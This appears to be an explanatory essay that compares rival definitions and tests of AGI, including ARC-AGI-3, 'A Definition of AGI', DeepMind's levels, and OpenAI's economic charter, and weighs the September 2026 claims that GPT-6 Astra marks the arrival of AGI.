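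Even complete information about the training would not settle whether Astra's score reflects its intelligence. Chollet's definition counts prior knowledge about the task, such as the fact that keys often open doors, against a system, but it doesn't count general strategies for learning, which he regards as part of intelligence. Astra's score therefore overstates its intelligence if training taught it what puzzle games are usually like, but is deserved if training taught it how to explore, guess and check. Chollet admits in a footnote that the line between knowledge and learning strategies is subjective, since knowledge also makes learning easier.

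The test doesn't measure the human players' priors either. They were adults with decades of experience, and many must have played video games before. The test therefore compares two learners with unknown head starts, which falls short of the fair test Chollet described.

A count of moves is also a rough measure of experience. The formula counts only new and relevant information, while the test counts every move, including those that carry out a plan the player has already worked out. The test also doesn't measure what happens between moves, so a model could consider thousands of possibilities before making one. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet deliberately left computing cost out of his formula because he treated it as a separate kind of efficiency, but an employer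 would still have to consider that Astra cost about 27 times as much per game.

How much the missing priors matter depends on the claim. Astra's result gives some support to a forecast that AI will soon learn unfamiliar office software in an afternoon, because an employer doesn't care whether the speed comes from intelligence or from having seen a thousand similar programs. But the source of the speed is crucial to a forecast about problems unlike anything in the training data. Neither the formula nor the test covers what an employee learns over months. Chollet assumed for simplicity that the system starts each task afresh.

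### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

OpenAI cited the 99.9% result when it announced that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize did not endorse that claim. It called the result a major milestone and real progress towards generalisation, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop, its co-founder, wrote that the evidence for such a claim was still lacking.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of that. Its games are turn-based and fully predictable, and each has a definite goal, whereas much of what people learn to do has none of these features. When the foundation launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

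This reasoning is sound and follows from the word "any" in the definition. But if 100% on these games doesn't establish general intelligence, the scores below 1% in March were weak evidence that AI was far from it. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless describes the official leaderboard as a way for the public to judge how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

In 2019 Chollet recommended that designers of intelligence tests check how well scores predict success at real tasks. The early signs for ARC-AGI-3 are mixed. Faisal reports that the organisers see a link between the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests and the year's mathematical proofs, but TNW notes that Astra scored no higher on one broad index than the model it replaced.

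### Does each new version move the target?

People in AI have complained for decades that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described critics responding to each success with "that's not thinking". Chollet answered this complaint in 2019, arguing that critics were right to lose interest in chess once computers played it well, because skill at chess is a sign of intelligence only in someone who had to learn it. He wrote that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

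That reply is much less convincing as a defence of replacing ARC-AGI, which he designed to be that kind of task. AI passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after its publication, on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months and on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. The foundation had a successor ready or in preparation each time. *ARC-AGI-3* openly calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

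The formula gives a good reason to replace such a test. Once a test is public, developers can train on similar material, which raises their systems' priors, so the same score later indicates less intelligence. Exam boards write new chemistry questions every year for the same reason, without changing what it means to know chemistry. The move from puzzles to games also fits the 2019 definition, because exploring and working out the goal are part of how people acquire skills. Up to this point, the foundation has changed the sample of tasks and kept the definition.

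ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may not fit the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Faisal reports that it will be about an "invention gap" and will require AI to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Inventing is different from learning efficiently, and most people learn new skills all their lives without inventing much. The test will still fit the definition if ordinary people can solve the new tasks as readily as they solved the games. If only exceptional people can, ARC Prize will be using the ARC-AGI name for a test of something closer to superintelligence.

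Chollet has suggested that the series will reach its end point, and AGI will have arrived, when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion is testable, at least in principle, and by this standard the speed with which AI mastered ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that the gap is closing. But the result depends on how hard the designers try, and failing to think of such a task does not prove that none exists. The criterion also considers only tasks that people do better than AI. AI could be far better than people at most intellectual work and still not meet the criterion because someone can find a simple game that it plays badly.

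## Scoring AI against a theory of human cognitive abilities

ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability. Another approach is to list the main human mental abilities and score an AI system on each. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors did this in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics.

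"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility (how broad its abilities are) and proficiency (how deep they go). Systems are scored from 0 to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. This standard is higher than it sounds, because a full score represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which most college graduates have not. The definition leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict how much paid work a system could do.

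### The theory and the ten domains

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which draws on about a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will usually do well on another but may be poor at mentally rotating shapes, so psychologists treat word knowledge and visual processing as separate abilities. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors started with 16 broad abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones.

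They gave each of their ten domains 10% of the marks:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
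| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, although it had passed the bar exam. Both models also scored zero on storing long-term memories, a domain whose tasks include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder.

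*A Definition of AGI* describes the tasks and gives sample questions, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train for the test, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in borrowing the structure from psychology. Psychologists settled on these abilities before anyone argued about AGI, so a developer can't claim success by picking the abilities its system happens to have. The tests and weights were chosen more recently, and Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that other weights would be reasonable. Aguilera Briones also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

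In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its latest score was for a year-old model. Newer models would probably score higher on reasoning, given their results on ARC-AGI. In the online essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory. He doubted that it would reach 100%, or that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

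### Combining ten scores into one

A system that gets full marks in eight domains and zero in the other two looks close to AGI if judged by its average score, 80%, but very far from it if judged by its lowest score, 0%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as members of one family of rules:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak domains more influence, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. When p is 0.5, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result. Eight of the uneven system's square roots are 10 and two are 0, so they average 8 and the system scores 64%. Fourati's own measure averages the results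 over all values of p from −1 to 1.

The choice of rule can change which of two systems comes out ahead:

| Rule | Eight domains at 100%, two at 0% | All ten domains at 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 80% | 64% |
| p = 0.5 | 64% | 64% |
| Fourati's measure | about 28% | 64% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 64% |

On Fourati's measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (These figures start from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.) Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it gets 30% of the marks for memory storage. Its average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its score on Fourati's measure would be about 55%, roughly 31 points higher.

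Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 models scored only about 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because percentages on the two scales aren't comparable. A better argument for the lower figure is that abilities depend on one another. For example, someone who can't remember last week's decisions will struggle to run a project, however well they reason.

But the strict rules have problems too. An adult born deaf would lose most of the marks for auditory processing. The lowest-score rule would then give her an overall score near zero, though nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task, so no single rule will suit every purpose.

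*A Definition of AGI* uses the average score but compares the mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. It warns that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing the full profile of scores, which is good advice, although the abstract gives only the totals.

### A forecast that depends on memory

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, forecasts progress on this score in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

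Khoja and Hiscott reached this view by going through the domains in which GPT-5 lost marks. They expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. On one set of visual reasoning tasks, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. On a test of whether events in a video were physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, but Khoja and Hiscott thought general progress might fix that too. The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024.

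Khoja's forecast depends on a breakthrough in memory because he set the threshold at 95%. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in memory storage would average only 90%, and to average above 95% a system must score more than 50% in every domain. If he had set the threshold at 90%, a system with no long-term memory could have met it, and by his own account ordinary engineering might have been enough.

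### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Two years earlier, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had proposed dividing AI systems into narrow and general ones and ranking each kind by performance. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was Exceptional but narrow. In 2023 they classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

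The scale helps explain why people who agree about what a system can do can still disagree about whether it is AGI. Some writers argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues equate this sense of AGI with their Emerging AGI level. They match OpenAI's economic definition to Exceptional AGI, three levels higher.

*A Definition of AGI* compares a system with well-educated adults, while Morris and colleagues compare it only with people who have the relevant skill. A model that scores higher on legal questions than most well-educated adults may still score lower than most lawyers. Skilled adults are the better comparison for employment forecasts because, as Todd points out, employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random.

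Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks count as "most", and their table has only two columns for breadth, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in more steps. The system with perfect scores in eight domains and zeros in two might count as Superhuman on "most tasks" if the tasks were spread evenly across the domains. But Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new tasks, so a system without memory might not count as general.

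In March 2026 another DeepMind team replaced the levels with a profile of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier tried with Hutter to capture intelligence in a single formula.

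Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten cognitive faculties, the result is the percentage of people the system outperforms. They do not combine the results, and they regard a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness.

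Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If people's scores on the faculties correlate at about 0.6, as broad mental abilities typically do, only about one person in eight would meet it. A system could therefore show a "significant weakness" by this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

The framework has no results yet for real systems, because there are no good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition to create such tests. Burnell and colleagues also want separate tests of a system's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

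Safety depends on a system's tendencies as well as its abilities, and on the order in which it gains those abilities. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could become very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* likewise notes that an AI able to create a pandemic virus, or to carry out cyberattacks on power grids and banks, might arrive before AGI. A safety rule triggered only by a high total score could therefore take effect too late, however the score is calculated.

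### Is a human profile the right template?

CHC theory separates two abilities when people who are good at one are often not good at the other. Machines' abilities may divide differently. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models, the main pattern after the general factor grouped school-level mathematics problems with coding, and harder mathematics with science. CHC would put both kinds of mathematics together. The pattern explained only about 7% of the variation, so it is only a hint that machines' abilities are structured differently.

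The scores in *A Definition of AGI* provide stronger evidence of a mismatch. Sight and hearing account for 20% of the marks, but 8 of the 10 marks for working memory also go to tasks involving images, sound or a mix of media. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and lost six of the other eight. Poor vision seems to have lowered its reasoning score too. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text. One weakness can therefore lower a machine's score in several domains, which makes the total hard to interpret.

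Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They present their list as a starting point. Basing the list on human abilities is reasonable for judging whether a system is as intelligent as a human, because people are then the standard. It is much less suitable for judging whether a system is useful or dangerous, since a machine could be either with a very unusual mix of abilities.

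### Do notes count as memory?

An AI system can often work around a missing faculty. It can keep a long record of its work in its context window instead of storing memories, or search the internet instead of recalling a fact. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Processing a long record takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect this workaround to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Internet search can find public facts, but it can't replace memory of private conversations and past work.

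Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often can't separate a model from its tools, and that a score without them would not reflect how the system performs in use. They want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, however it stores it. But they acknowledge that nobody thinks a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system may search the internet. They require at least that the people it is compared with get the same tools.

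These two positions could give very different scores to GPT-6 Astra, which did best on ARC-AGI-3 when it had automatic summaries of its earlier moves. Under *A Definition of AGI*, the summaries would probably count as a workaround, whereas Burnell and colleagues would count them as part of the system's memory. A tester could find out whether the summaries would still work after three months by giving the system a three-month task.

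### Are people general?

The most radical objection is that human intelligence is not general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that we feel general only because we don't notice what we can't do. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Majumdar makes a similar point about arithmetic and adds that people differ too much for "human level" to be a precise standard.

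Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already argued online with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about whether human intelligence is general. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

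Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction, but much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hendrycks and Morris use it in the ordinary sense, as in "general practitioner", a doctor who treats a wide range of illnesses but can't perform brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues also call the definition from Morris and colleagues unachievable, partly because no single method can be best at every possible problem. But that mathematical result covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while Morris and colleagues ask only for good performance on most of the cognitive tasks that people do.

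Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning the ability to learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect progress to come from specialised systems, and see no reason why the same AI should both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

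This definition is based on learning ability, and they acknowledge that it is close to Chollet's. Unlike his formula, it doesn't discount prior knowledge. They also leave "useful" undefined and propose no test. They criticise other definitions for requiring an endless checklist of tasks, but anyone who measures speed of learning also has to choose which tasks the system should learn. And although they reject generality, they require success at *any* task people can do, which is broader than Hendrycks's requirement because his covers only mental abilities.

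Their proposal would still change some forecasts. A group of specialised systems could transform science even if none of them had a balanced profile, and someone watching only the AGI score might not anticipate this. The two measures can also give different results for a single system. GPT-6 Astra already adapted to the ARC-AGI-3 games at superhuman speed, but if its notes don't count as memory, it could still get zero for long-term storage, which would limit its AGI score to 90%.

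## OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the claims of September 2026

*A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out how much paid work a system could do, but OpenAI's best-known definition is based entirely on that. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a performance definition, because it doesn't matter how a system does the work or how much training it needed.

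OpenAI also uses a looser wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans this means, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools. The charter is more specific but leaves some of the same questions unanswered.

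### Autonomous, outperform, most, valuable

The word *autonomous* rules out a system that needs a person to guide each step. An AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct could double the lawyer's output and still not count. But the charter doesn't specify whether the system has to work alone for an hour or a month. Autonomy also depends on permission. A hospital may require a doctor to approve every prescription even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the doctors do. If the definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on such policies, we have to read the charter as describing what the system could do if people let it.

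*Outperform* could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a good translator but costs a hundredth as much outperforms the translator on cost but not on quality. The standard also depends on who AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues, who compare AI with skilled adults, matched OpenAI's definition to their 99th-percentile level. Comparing AI with the average adult would set a far lower bar for legal work, since the average adult can't do any.

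Whether an AI outperforms people at *most* work depends on how work is counted. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, 60 do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do office jobs for $80,000. An AI that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers has beaten people at 40% of the jobs, so it isn't AGI if work is counted by jobs. But the office workers earn $3.2 million of the $5 million total, so the AI has beaten people at 64% of the work measured by pay, which would make it AGI.

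*Economically valuable* is the hardest part to define. Johnson objects that the value of work depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. The list of valuable work also changes as AI improves, because when machines do a job cheaply, its price usually falls and people move to other work. Most Americans worked in farming in 1800, so by that year's standards modern farm machinery has gone a long way towards outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A forecast based on the charter therefore needs to specify the year whose jobs and wages it uses.

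Aguilera Briones found that, without evidence of AI replacing labour, it was unclear whether current systems met economic definitions of AGI. Such evidence would help but is indirect, since companies may take years to adopt a system that is already better than their staff, or may replace staff with a system that is worse but cheaper.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For seven years, these ambiguities could have cost Microsoft or OpenAI a great deal of money. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract later became an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft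 and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI in almost exactly the charter's words.

The two companies had opposite interests in how to read those words, since OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft would lose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In the summary that Willison quotes, profit is the only test, while The Decoder says it was added to the requirement about work.

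Accountants can apply a profit test, but it has little to do with intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. A system that outperformed people at every job might never earn that much if rival companies sold equally good systems and drove prices down.

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October 2025 under which OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its right to use the models would last until 2032, whether or not AGI had been reached.

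Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide. The question no longer needed an answer after April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would stop being exclusive and that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause had ceased to apply. That same month Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new company principles, which put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

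At the end of 2025, a declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel, with a lot of money at stake. By September 2026, such a declaration had no effect on the contract, so nobody had to show that it was true.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra in early September that he personally believed AGI had arrived and that others could decide for themselves. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) takes its title from his closing words. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the term AGI.

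Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer. Engineers used to write a special connector for each program an AI agent needed, but Astra can use the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. This is relevant to the charter because a great deal of paid work happens in software that has no other interface. Brockman was vaguer about the date of AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

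On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and expected to sell it many more chips. Huang had also declared AGI in March. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he was then answering a different question, whether an AI could build a billion-dollar business. TechSpot adds that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

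The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, examined both men's statements within days in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". That seems right. The Next Web reported that Brockman was using the "generally smarter than humans" wording, but none of the remarks it quoted contains a definition.

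On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. His argument depends on what the models can do and how well people can supervise them, so it would be just as strong without the term AGI.

### How Astra scores

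OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with several of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
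| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions, with tools) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a broad summary) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra's mathematics is extraordinary, in research as well as on benchmarks. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a formula about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years.

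The scores on computer use and professional work support Brockman's claim less well. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still scored below 50%. An employer who let it do such tasks unsupervised would have to check nearly all of its work. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra finished.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the charter requires a system to outperform humans, but OpenAI's tables have no human scores. Astra outperforms skilled office workers on AutomationBench if they would score 35% under the same conditions, but is far behind them if they would score 90%. The tables also make it hard to single out Astra as the first AGI, because Claude Fable 5.1 did better on the broadest measure and would also qualify if overall test results were the basis for the title.

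The AGI Society adds that we shouldn't credit Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced it, and Astra wrote the proposed proof in a form a computer could check. Because the charter uses the plural "systems", a company whose models can together do most economically valuable work might satisfy it, but that is a different claim from Huang's.

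### Two measures of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, introduced in 2025, fits the company's charter much better than any of these. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's launch materials for Astra did not include a GDPval score, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026).

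When GDPval came out, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, so Astra would probably have scored well. But this figure counts ties as successes, while the charter requires the AI to do better. Each task also comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the AI hands in its work once. Real jobs involve finding out what a client wants, noticing that a file is out of date, and fixing the work after complaints.

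The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. An AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, a month after the first GDPval results, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

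Both tests measure economically valuable work, yet at nearly the same time AI came close to matching professionals on one and failed almost completely on the other. The results differ because the designers chose different work and gave the AI different shares of each job. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% result is too old to predict how Astra would do. But the gap between the two results shows how much room the charter leaves for choosing a convenient test.

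### One model under several definitions

Astra's standing also depends on whether the definition is about paid work at all:

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at work (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforming humans, without supervision, at most valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, no human scores | Not shown |
| Output on hard intellectual problems | Expert-level answers | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, new results on prime numbers | Met in mathematics |
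| Profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | Full marks in ten mental abilities | No published total; long-term memory in doubt | Probably not met |
| Efficiency (Chollet) | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Met on those games, unknown elsewhere |
| Conversation (Turing) | Passing for a person in typed conversation | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Almost certainly met |

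Two of these verdicts could change even if Astra stayed the same. Brockman told Stratechery that it was a detail whether a system stores memories in its own parameters or in written notes. If *A Definition of AGI* counted written notes as memory, Astra might get some of the marks for long-term memory. The verdict on conversation rests on earlier GPT models, the only ones the AGI Society cites for the imitation game. A newer model could in principle do worse at passing for human, even if it were just as capable of doing so, because its developers had trained it to be open about being an AI.

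Astra's mathematics is the evidence for the forecast that AI will soon transform mathematics, so that forecast doesn't depend on which row we choose. But a forecast that AI will soon replace most office staff depends on the top row, where the evidence is weakest.

### The argument that AGI arrived years ago

Some researchers think AGI arrived before Brockman said it had. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* presents a more recent version of Agüera y Arcas's argument, which treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Developers trained those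 models only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. In his view, a machine that masters language can take on an open-ended range of other tasks.

In people, language and reasoning are more separate than this suggests. Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. His reply seems fair, because his argument is about how these models work, not about brains.

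His definition is very permissive, though. If a system can be general while doing nearly everything badly, we can infer almost nothing about jobs or danger from the arrival of AGI. Morris and colleagues allowed for this by putting such systems at their lowest level, Emerging AGI.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego proposed a stricter standard in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, superhuman ability or a human way of thinking. No person has the first three, and requiring the fourth would exclude intelligent aliens. They also argued that we should attribute general intelligence to machines on the same basis as we do to other people, by what they say and do.

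They are right that many objections to AGI set a standard that nobody would apply to a person. Their comparison is less convincing for abilities we haven't tested, because a machine may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, as with GPT-4's bar exam.

### Marcus, Goertzel and Bach

Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus was objecting to how Huang supported his claim, so the criticism holds regardless of what Astra can do.

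Marcus also pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had agreed on for a bet. They would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system is general. Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, but others include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Forrester's blog objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is reasonable, since hardly anyone alive could manage eight. Although passing would clearly show that a system is general, a system might fail and still be as general as most people.

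Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. But under an economic definition, doing the same work faster counts towards AGI. His remark also describes his own use of the model, and it doesn't fit well with an improvement to a formula that mathematicians had failed to improve for 80 years.

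Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. He imagines one that is more compact than a human, has read far less, and still learns and reasons much better. Like Chollet's, this definition is based on learning efficiency, and language models look poor by it. But no human meets it either, because it requires a system to be much better than humans. His objection is a reason to think that today's methods are wasteful, but not that their results fall short of human intelligence.

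Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales gave the most testable reply. He told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

### Why the definitions disagree now

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has suggested that definitions of AGI diverge more as AGI gets nearer. Similarly, someone driving to Chicago from a thousand miles away doesn't need to know which street they are going to, but it matters a lot by the time they reach the suburbs.

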